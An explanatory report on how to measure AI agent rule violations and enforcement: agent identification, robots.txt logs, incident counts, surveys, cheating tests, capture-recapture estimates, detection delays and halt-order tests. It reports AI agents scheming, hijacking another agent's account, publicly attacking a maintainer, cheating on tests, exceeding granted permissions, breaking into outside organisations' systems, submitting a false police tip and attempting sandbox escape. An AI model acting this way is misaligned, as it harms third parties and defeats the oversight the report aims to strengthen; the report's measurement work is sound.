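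Raw counts are even more misleading when the number of agents is growing quickly. Fortune reported HUMAN Security figures showing that traffic from agents that take actions on websites, such as clicking links and filling out forms, grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. If the 10,000 agents in the example became 800,000, and the number of signed agents rose from 800 to 60,000, a company could truthfully announce a 75-fold increase in signed agents even though the number of unsigned agents had grown from 9,200 to 740,000.

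Operators may have good commercial reasons not to declare their agents. A signature makes it easier for sites to admit an agent, but also to block it. If many sites block declared agents but admit those that look like people, honest operators lose business to those who don't declare their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the example of BrowserUse, which advertises an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

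Sites could encourage agents to sign their requests by giving signed agents faster service or access to more pages. Blocking all unsigned requests is much riskier, because most browsers do not sign their requests and the site would lock out its human customers. Meunier and Major also warn that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated or evading anything.

Traceability can fall even if every agent declares itself. Suppose 100 practices each have an agent with its own marketplace account, and none of the agents signs its requests. The practices then all move to a platform that signs every request but shops through one shared account. Signature adoption rises from zero to 100%, but the marketplace can no longer tell the practices apart. To prevent this, each agent would need to carry separate proof of who authorised it and for what, which Meunier and Major leave to a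 future specification. Until sites can verify that proof, they should report signed traffic separately for platforms that keep a record of each customer's requests and platforms that do not.

### Estimating undeclared agents

Calculating the share of agents that declare themselves requires an estimate of how many do not. One approach is fingerprinting, which recognises software by its technical traits and patterns of behaviour, without relying on it to identify itself. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) and *FP-Agent* (2026) develop fingerprinting methods for AI agents that browse the web.

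A detector of this kind makes mistakes in both directions, so the number of visits it flags is not the number of undeclared agents. Auditors can correct for this by sending undeclared agents of their own to the site, as a seeded test, and by asking volunteers to browse it. Suppose the detector catches 60% of the seeded agents and wrongly flags 1% of the volunteers. It then flags 1,800 of 100,000 ordinary visits that carry no declaration. If *a* is the number of those visits that come from agents:

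**0.60 × *a* + 0.01 × (100,000 − *a*) = 1,800**

This gives about 1,360 agent visits, of which the detector flagged about 810. The other 990 or so flags were human visits. If the detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of human visits instead of 1%, the estimate from the same 1,800 flags would fall to about 510 agent visits.

When undeclared agents are a small part of traffic, a tiny error in the detector can change the estimate by more than half. Auditors should publish the estimate as a range and repeat both tests whenever the detector changes. The seeded agents should resemble those in current use, since a detector that catches last year's tools may miss new ones.

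### The privacy objection

A universal ID for agents could expose the people who use them. An agent may search for medical advice, contact a journalist or look for a new job, and a persistent ID would let others link those activities. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. They add that attackers could use leaked logs to pick valuable targets and learn which services a target's agent visits, then plant malicious instructions there.

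Chan and colleagues reply that linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can share customer information in a criminal investigation. An ID could also prove that a real person is responsible for the agent without revealing who. They accept that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. A rule could, for instance, require it for large payments but not for reading public pages.

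Web Bot Auth avoids part of the problem because a key normally represents a company or service, and Meunier and Major caution against tying one to an individual. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes further, proposing a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit traffic volume, without linking a request to a specific sender. The working group is giving the idea serious consideration. For the group's July 2026 meeting, the IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes each for the anonymous system and Meunier and Major's.

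Anonymous authentication can stop an agent from flooding a site, but it prevents attribution by design, so an indicator of traceability should not count requests authenticated this way as identified. An intermediary preserves attribution if it answers legitimate disclosure requests in time. Auditors could test this by submitting such requests about seeded agents and recording the share answered correctly and on time. They should also submit requests that don't meet the conditions for disclosure, to check that the intermediary refuses them.

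## Counting rule violations by AI agents

The sanctioned-violation rate is a share of all violations, but nobody has a complete count of those. Four methods give partial counts. Researchers can collect public reports of agents misbehaving, websites can log requests that break their rules, researchers can survey organisations about what their agents have done, and testers can put agents in situations where they could cheat. The result of each method can change even if agents are no more likely to break rules than before, often because of the denominator.

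| Method | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Incidents that someone noticed and published | None for agent activity, though researchers may know how many posts they searched |
| Traffic logs | Requests that go against a site's stated rule | Requests from bots that the site can identify |
| Surveys | Organisations that report a violation | Organisations that answered |
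| Controlled tests | Test runs in which an agent broke a rule | All test runs |

The ideal denominator would be the number of actions that agents take in real use. None of the four methods provides it.

### Public reports

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems misbehaving outside the laboratory. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and they define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Their count also includes related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four steps:

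1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A fast, cheap language model screened the posts, with instructions to keep doubtful cases. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. They merged posts about the same event and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents. A single story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

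Not every incident in this count is a rule violation. One agent that lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account to keep posting, which clearly broke a rule. Another recommended a software design that would keep it in a central role, and later admitted to a "control bias". The advice was bad but may not have broken any rule.

The total also depends heavily on the minimum score the researchers chose. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, so a threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182. A post with a score of 5 shows clear evidence of behaviour that looks more like scheming than an ordinary error, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. None of the incidents scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python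 library, who had rejected its code.

Scoring errors could also inflate the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 after testing nine models on 52 posts that two people had also scored. Its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two people agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to rule out a small error rate. If the model wrongly gave a qualifying score to even 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, those errors would account for about 370 of the 895.

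The trend is more informative than the total. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two baselines:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9x |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7x |
| Posts expressing a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3x |

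The 1.7x baseline tests whether people were simply posting more about scheming, and the 1.3x baseline (1.39x in an appendix, which makes little difference) tests whether they were complaining more about AI in general. Incidents grew much faster than either baseline, so neither explanation accounts for most of the increase. Scoring errors probably don't either, because at a constant error rate, the number of wrongly included posts would have grown by only about 1.7x.

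The incident counts are not adjusted for growth in the use of agents. If people gave agents five times as much work in the last month as in the first, incidents could rise fivefold without any agent becoming more likely to misbehave. Growth on that scale is plausible. HUMAN Security reported roughly 80-fold annual growth in agent traffic, which at a steady pace would be about 4.2-fold over the four months between the start of the first month and the start of the last. The comparison is rough, since many of the incidents involve coding agents, which HUMAN Security's figures may not reflect, but it shows that growth in agent use could explain most of the increase.

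Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a model's propensity to scheme would require counting the interactions in which it could have schemed but did not, which their method cannot do. They also list other possible causes, including more capable models and changes in what users choose to report. Several widely used agent products came out during the five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal agents.

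Dividing the growth in incidents by the estimated growth in agent use removes the effect of increased use. If use tripled while incidents rose 4.9-fold, incidents per unit of use rose about 1.6-fold. That increase still combines changes in how agents behave with changes in how often people notice, post about and document incidents.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the exact counts as 306 in July and 158 in June, with 1,664 so far in 2026.

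The doubling is less alarming when viewed over a longer period. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 in the last month of the original study. June also seems to have been unusually quiet, since the other months of 2026 averaged at least 200 incidents. If the Observatory's method has stayed the same, incidents seem to have fallen and then returned to their earlier level. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI also disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and the publicity may have made people more likely to post about their own agents.

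All these counts probably miss most incidents. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded this year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Many other developers cannot share transcripts because their employers' work is confidential, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual happened. People harmed by an agent may know even less. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent in Australia that removed a gym member from the waiting list for a class so that its user could get a place. The member could easily have taken this for a booking error.

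Collections based on news reports miss even more. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, added 148 records of all kinds between May and July 2026. The Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone.

### Traffic logs

Website logs can record violations that nobody posts about. The best-known measure uses robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors should not fetch. TollBit, which helps publishers monitor AI bots and charge them for access, compares bots' requests with the robots.txt files of the sites in its network. The company has a commercial interest in showing that bots ignore these files.

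TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports 13% for the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* gives TollBit's fourth-quarter figure as 30%. People cite both as TollBit's result for 2025, though each covers only one quarter.

| Quarter | Share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% |

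The number of requests that ignored robots.txt grew even faster than their share. Digiday reports that scraping by AI bots grew by 29% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, and by another 20% from the third to the fourth. If the shares and growth rates cover comparable sites, about 3.5 times as many requests ignored robots.txt in the fourth quarter as in the second.

These figures cover all AI bots, including crawlers that collect training data, not just agents. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer ChatGPT users' questions, is closer to an agent. In the fourth quarter, 42% of its requests went to sites that had explicitly disallowed it.

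#### When more rules produce more violations

A request can only count as a violation if the site has a rule against it, so the share of requests that break a rule can rise as more sites add rules, even if every bot behaves as before. In July 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had a rule naming GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data.

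Suppose that two bots visit 1,000 sites and request 100 pages from each. One obeys robots.txt and stays away from any site that disallows it, while the other ignores the file. The number of sites with a rule against both bots then doubles:

| | 200 sites have a rule | 400 sites have a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the obedient bot | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Requests from the other bot | 100,000 | 100,000 |
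| Requests that ignore a rule | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of all requests | 11% | 25% |

The share more than doubles because the disobedient bot now has more rules to break and the obedient one sends fewer requests, which makes the denominator smaller. The same effects could explain part of the real increase from 13% to 30%. To find out how much, TollBit would need to publish the figure for a fixed group of sites whose rules did not change.

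Differences between regions are misleading for the same reason. TollBit found that sites in the Asia-Pacific region received more than three times as many AI requests as American sites in the second quarter of 2025. But only 13.5% of the Asia-Pacific sites disallowed GPTBot, compared with 52.5% of the American sites. A bot that ignored robots.txt everywhere could visit the Asia-Pacific sites more often and still break fewer rules there.

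A better denominator is the number of sites that disallow a particular bot. In the example, the bot that follows the rules would score 0% and the bot that ignores them would score 100%, however many sites had rules. TollBit has published some figures of this kind for Europe. PPC Land (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each fetched disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it.

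According to the same report, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites. This figure is not comparable to the earlier 30% in TollBit's series and is not evidence that compliance improved, because it is a share of fetchers rather than requests, covers only one region and leaves out training crawlers.

#### Disagreement over whether the rule applies

Some operators deny that these requests are violations. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each request. Perplexity takes the same position on its fetcher, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

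Operators can argue that a person doesn't consult robots.txt before opening a page in a browser, and that a user may see little difference in asking an assistant to open it. But the publisher loses a reader, and perhaps advertising revenue, if the user reads only the assistant's answer. TollBit avoids this dispute by counting every request for a disallowed page, whatever the operator's policy.

Operators' policies also change. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed the language about ChatGPT-User complying with robots.txt on 9 December 2025, about three-quarters of the way through a quarter in which 42% of ChatGPT-User's requests went to sites that disallowed it. Such requests conflicted with OpenAI's own documentation until that change, but not afterwards. A useful log report would give one figure for all requests that ignore robots.txt and another for those that also break the operator's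 stated policy.

Logs also miss undeclared agents, which according to TollBit include the one in Perplexity's Comet browser. Requests from Perplexity's declared bots fell by 19% in one quarter, and TollBit suggests that the company may have switched to outside scrapers or disguised labels. If so, a log would show fewer violations by Perplexity even if the actual number had risen. Interpreting any fall in the count therefore requires estimates of undeclared traffic.

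### Surveys of organisations

Most agents inside companies leave no trace on public websites, so surveys are one of the few sources of information about them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. The survey received 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

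Only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceeded their permissions. Zenity's chief executive described scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which appears to count everyone outside that 8% as having them routinely. But 53% and 8% leave 39% unaccounted for, and some of those respondents may not have known whether their agents had exceeded their permissions. The 8% may also include respondents whose organisations missed violations, since only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

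As with the Alliance's survey on telling agents from people, the denominator is organisations rather than actions. This makes the figure a poor measure of change, because almost any organisation will eventually have a violation if its agents do enough work. Suppose that one agent action in a million exceeds its permissions:

| Agent actions in a year | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
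| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% |

An organisation whose agents go from 10,000 actions a year to 10 million will almost certainly change its survey answer from "no" to "yes", even though its agents are as reliable as before. Once nearly every organisation answers "yes", the survey result would barely change even if agents became ten times more likely to exceed their permissions.

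A better survey would ask how many violations the organisation recorded in the past three months, how many actions its agents took and how it looks for violations. Many respondents would not be able to answer, and the share who could would be worth tracking too. The survey should also separate agents that used access someone had given them by mistake from agents that worked around a restriction. Both may exceed their intended permissions, but the remedy for mistaken access is to correct the settings.

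### Controlled tests

Controlled tests have the clearest denominator, because the tester sets the number of runs and can examine every one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), run by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Results varied widely even within one company, as Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

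Testers choose situations in which cheating is possible and tempting, and most ordinary tasks offer less opportunity, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat at work. An average can also hide a serious weakness. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average of 0.8%. Someone planning to use the model for that kind of task would need to know about the 20%.

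Measuring a low rate also requires many runs. If a tester ran each of 25 scenarios ten times, 0.8% would be two runs out of 250, and one more case of cheating would raise the rate by half. Testers should therefore publish the number of runs and the results for each scenario alongside the percentage.

Tests are most useful for separating changes in agents from changes in how people use them. A tester can run the same scenarios on old and new models and compare how often each breaks the rules. If public reports of violations increase fivefold while test results stay level, the increase is more likely due to growth in use or reporting than to worse behaviour. Testers should keep at least some scenarios secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

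The results also need to be weighted by how much people use each model. Suppose that 80% of agent tasks run on a model that cheats in 1% of tests and 20% on a cheaper model that cheats in 60%. The weighted rate is 12.8%. If the cheaper model's share grows to 40%, the rate rises to 24.6%, although neither model has changed. An unweighted average would stay at 30.5% and would not show the increase.

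Shaffer Shane and colleagues developed their search of public posts partly because of doubts about tests. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and an artificial scenario may show what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. They also found the reverse problem, cases in which Gemini's written reasoning treated an ordinary conversation as a test. Tests and public reports have different weaknesses, so a trend that appears in both deserves more confidence than a trend found in only one.

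### Estimating violations that nobody recorded

Two incomplete lists of violations can sometimes be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what proportion of a new catch is marked.

Suppose that an online marketplace's software flags 200 violations by shopping agents in a month. Sellers separately complain about 150, and 30 of those are also among the 200. The software therefore caught 30 of the 150 violations in the complaints, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all violations, the total is 200 ÷ 0.20, or 1,000. The general formula is:

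**estimated total = violations on one list × violations on the other ÷ violations on both**

**200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000**

The two lists contain 320 different violations, since 30 appear on both. About 680 therefore went unrecorded. If someone able to act reads both lists, the marketplace detected about 32% of all violations, which is an estimate of the detection rate in the enforcement chain.

Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. With an overlap of 30, a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,250. The range would be much wider with an overlap of only five or six.

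The larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that a violation's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. In practice, large and dramatic violations are often more likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. If the true number of violations were 2,000, independent lists of 200 and 150 would share about 15. If they shared 30 because dramatic cases were more likely to appear on both, the formula would still give 1,000, half the true number.

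The opposite error occurs when the lists tend to include different kinds of violations. The software might monitor payments while sellers complain mostly about abusive messages. If the overlap fell to ten for this reason, the estimate would rise to 3,000. The overlap can also shrink if sellers don't complain about orders the software has already blocked.

Separating dramatic violations from minor ones can remove much of the bias. In this example there are really 2,200 violations, and each list catches half of the dramatic ones but only 5% of the minor ones:

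| | Flagged by software | In complaints | On both lists | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Minor | 100 | 100 | 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All, calculated together | 200 | 200 | 55 | 727 | 2,200 |

A single estimate for all violations gives 727, about a third of the true number, while adding the separate estimates for the two groups gives the correct total. The method would not be this accurate with real data. The estimate for minor violations depends on only five violations that appear on both lists, and the lists would still have to be independent within each group.

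Existing incident collections show how severe the problem can be. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April lists seven new records in the AI Incident Database under failures of agents and workflow software. At least four events on the database's list also appear in *Scheming in the wild*: the blog post about the matplotlib maintainer, two cases in which coding agents deleted large amounts of data, and an outage at Amazon's cloud business. With the 698 incidents in *Scheming in the wild* and an overlap of four, the capture-recapture formula would give 698 × 7 ÷ 4, or a total of about 1,220 incidents.

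If there were 1,220 incidents in total, the search of X found 57% of them, which is hard to believe when so many users have no reason to post or are not allowed to. The overlap between the two lists is large because the same publicity put these events on both. Three of the four shared events attracted at least six posts each, whereas most of the 698 incidents found on X appeared in only one. Some of the seven events on the other list may also fall outside the five months of the X search, and removing any unmatched ones would lower the estimate further. The 1,220 is therefore much more useful as an example of how dependent lists can distort an estimate than as an estimate itself.

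Errors in matching the lists can distort the estimate. If the marketplace failed to recognise six of the 30 shared cases, the overlap would fall to 24 and the estimate would rise to 1,250. False matches lower the estimate, and they are a real risk with agents because many incidents sound alike. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' software merged six separate reports of Claude deleting users' data into one incident, and the researchers separated them only after checking by hand. Matching by a shared order number or transaction code would be far more reliable than comparing descriptions.

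The most reliable way to get independent lists is to create one by random sampling. The marketplace could have reviewers examine randomly chosen agent orders without knowing which ones the software had flagged. If they found 50 violations and the software had flagged ten of them, its detection rate would be about 20%. This estimate does not assume that sellers complain about a representative mix of cases. The reviewers would still miss violations that leave no sign in the records, including those an agent has concealed, so the true detection rate could be lower.

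## Measuring how often and how quickly violations bring consequences

Once auditors have estimated how many violations occur, they can work out what share of them bring a consequence. Suppose that a marketplace estimates its detection rate from a random check of agents' orders and gets these results:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Violations (estimated) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Detection rate (estimated) | 20% | 10% |
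| Violations detected | 200 | 400 |
| Sanctions that took effect | 100 | 200 |
| Share of detected violations sanctioned | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all violations sanctioned | 10% | 5% |

The sanctioned-violation rate has halved because the enforcement team now detects a smaller share of violations. Judged only by the cases it knows about, the team seems to be doing twice as much work just as well, since it still sanctions half of them.

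Since the rate depends on an estimate, the marketplace should publish it as a range. If the marketplace detected between 8% and 15% of violations in the second year, the 400 detected cases imply a total of about 2,700 to 5,000 violations and a sanctioned-violation rate of 4% to 7.5%. The rate therefore fell as long as it was above 7.5% in the first year.

### Five measures to publish

The sanctioned-violation rate does not capture speed, and it shows nothing about what principals do after a sanction. Five other measures help with this:

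| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of known cases closed with a consequence | Cases detected in a period that have brought an effective consequence, divided by all cases detected in that period |
| Time to detection | From the violation until someone able to act notices it |
| Time to consequence | From detection until a consequence takes effect |
| Repeat violations | Share of sanctioned principals that commit another violation within a year of the consequence taking effect |
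| Halt time | From an order to stop an agent until its last action |

The first four indicators require only a case log that records the principal, the dates of each violation and its detection, and the date and type of each consequence. The log should list penalties for the principal separately from corrections to the agent. Halt time requires a separate test.

### How long violations go unnoticed

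On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The dates come from the police statement, which The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports:

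| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, though the delay was 81 days, closer to three months. Better monitoring could shorten the 72 days it took to detect the tip, and a reporting deadline could shorten the nine days it then took to report it. According to CPO Magazine, a bill passed in Illinois requires developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours. Anthropic took three times that long to report the false tip, although the tip probably would not qualify as critical.

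*Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached investigators, although the police had it in their records the whole time. This limited the damage, but it does not count as detection, because nobody at the department knew that an AI agent had made up a witness.

Whether the tip counts as a violation depends on whose rule the log applies. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nevertheless lists sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted as one of four categories of unintended behaviour. The police were mainly concerned that someone had sent them false information. A log should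 name the rule it applies in each case, or auditors may leave out harmful actions that the principal forgot to forbid.

Anthropic told the police it had ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Neither Anthropic nor the police reported a penalty, so the log entry would show only a correction.

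Other violations have gone unnoticed for longer. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Fortune reported that none of the three had noticed before Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion, from January, in transcripts that the July search had missed. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later, and then searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious.

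In all of these cases except the July break-in, which Hugging Face detected itself, the developer detected the violation and those affected noticed nothing. A log should therefore record who detected each violation. If nearly all detections come from the companies running the agents, the figures depend on how hard those companies look and how much they choose to disclose.

A better search can also make detection look slower. Suppose a company finds ten violations, each after five days, then searches its archive and finds five more that are each 200 days old. Its average time to detection rises from five days to 70, even though it now knows about more of its violations. Seeded tests avoid this problem because the auditors know when they planted each violation. They can report the share of planted violations that someone noticed within a day, a week and a month, keeping unnoticed ones in the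 denominator.

Time to detection and time to consequence can differ greatly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from early 2026 in which a few human contractors used a flaw to access Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so a faster response would have made almost no difference to the total exposure.

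### Open cases and repeat violations

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), is still pending. The state filed it on 16 November 2026, 118 days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The time to consequence is therefore longer than 118 days, but the exact figure is not yet known.

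Leaving open cases out of the average makes enforcement look faster than it is. Suppose a regulator detects 100 violations in January. By the end of April, 40 have brought a consequence, after an average of 45 days, and 60 are still open. That average covers only the cases resolved fastest. The regulator should report that 40% of January's cases had brought a consequence by the end of April, and that the median time to consequence is not yet known because fewer than half have brought one. It can then compare January's cases with those from later months at the same number of days after detection.

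Counting proceedings instead of violations can count the same violation more than once. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case that an OpenAI spokesperson called "completely without merit". The European Commission has also asked OpenAI for information about the attack. All three proceedings belong under one incident in the log.

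Repeat violations can show whether consequences change anything, but only if the log dates each violation by when it happened. Anthropic disclosed the first three intrusions on 30 July and discovered the Philadelphia tip on 28 September. The model had submitted the tip 12 days before the disclosure, so it is not evidence that the corrections failed. A log that used discovery dates would make the tip look like a new violation after Anthropic had promised to do better.

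A measure of repeat violations should account for growth in activity. If a principal's agents commit 10 violations in 1 million actions before a fine and 20 in 5 million afterwards, the principal is a repeat violator, but its violation rate has fallen from 10 per million to 4. Enforcers tend to watch a principal more closely after sanctioning it, so they may detect a larger share of its violations. The measure also misses principals that return under a new name.

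### Testing halt orders

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast by human standards, but 1,000 agents that each act once every five seconds could take up to 7,000 more actions in that time.

The 35 seconds also begin only when someone gives the order. Even an instant halt would have done little to shorten the nine days it took to trace the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI. Stopping the model's output may not stop a program that the agent has scheduled on another company's server or, as Reid and colleagues warn, the sub-agents it has created.

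A halt test should therefore measure the time until the last effect outside the system:

1. Auditors choose running jobs at random, without warning the staff who operate them. Some of the jobs should have sub-agents or use outside services.
2. An authorised person gives the order, and the auditors note the time.
3. The auditors watch the accounts, servers and services that the agent could reach, and record its last action on any of them.
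4. They publish the median time, the slowest time and the number of jobs that did not stop.

Reporting only the median could hide the important failures. If 97 of 100 jobs stop within 35 seconds, two take ten minutes and one is still running after an hour, the median is excellent, but an attacker or a misbehaving agent needs only that last job. Small tests are also weak evidence of reliability. If all 30 jobs in a test stop as ordered, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

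Some systems stop an agent without waiting for an order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Its halt time is close to zero, but only for behaviour it recognises. The useful measures are the share of seeded escape attempts it blocks and the share of harmless actions it blocks by mistake.

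Governments can also order a halt. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the order as part of a de facto licensing system. The order is good evidence that a government can take a leading model off the market for 19 days. It should count as a sanction only if the violation that prompted it can be recorded in the log, since a government may also restrict a model because of what it might do. The order also relied on the company's control of its models, so it would not have stopped copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

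### What the European AI Office has done since August

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces its rules for general-purpose models, including those that run agents, and gained formal powers to do so on 2 August 2026. By early December it had made public use of only one of them:

| Power | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Request information and documents | Yes, from August |
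| Get access to a model to evaluate it | None |
| Require a provider to reduce risks | None |
| Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None |
| Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with it.

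By mid-October the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

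A request for information is a step towards deciding on a consequence, so it belongs in the log as enforcement activity, not as a sanction. It is unclear whether the intrusions broke the Act. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, while Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Until the Commission or a court decides, the log should list the intrusions as alleged violations of the Act.

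Four months without a fine is weak evidence of poor enforcement. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against large platforms within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the AI Act to start similarly, with more corrective orders than large fines (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). He adds that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine, which is another reason to record each type of consequence separately.

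Limited staff may slow the office down. Pisonero Hernández reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. Open cases per investigator are worth tracking because they can rise well before consequences start to take longer. A slow case may also expire, since the procedural rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* include limitation periods.

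The AI Office already collects some of the data needed for better figures. Each complaint from the public receives a reference number, so the office could report how many complaints it received each quarter and how many led to consequences. These figures would cover only part of its work, because the public cannot use this channel to complain about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on those models have their own channel, and insiders can report violations anonymously.

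### When few sanctions mean good compliance

A low number of sanctions may be a good sign. Agents may rarely break rules, or an enforcer may fix many problems before they need a penalty. The European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. If a company fixes a safety problem after such talks, a count of sanctions will not include that correction.

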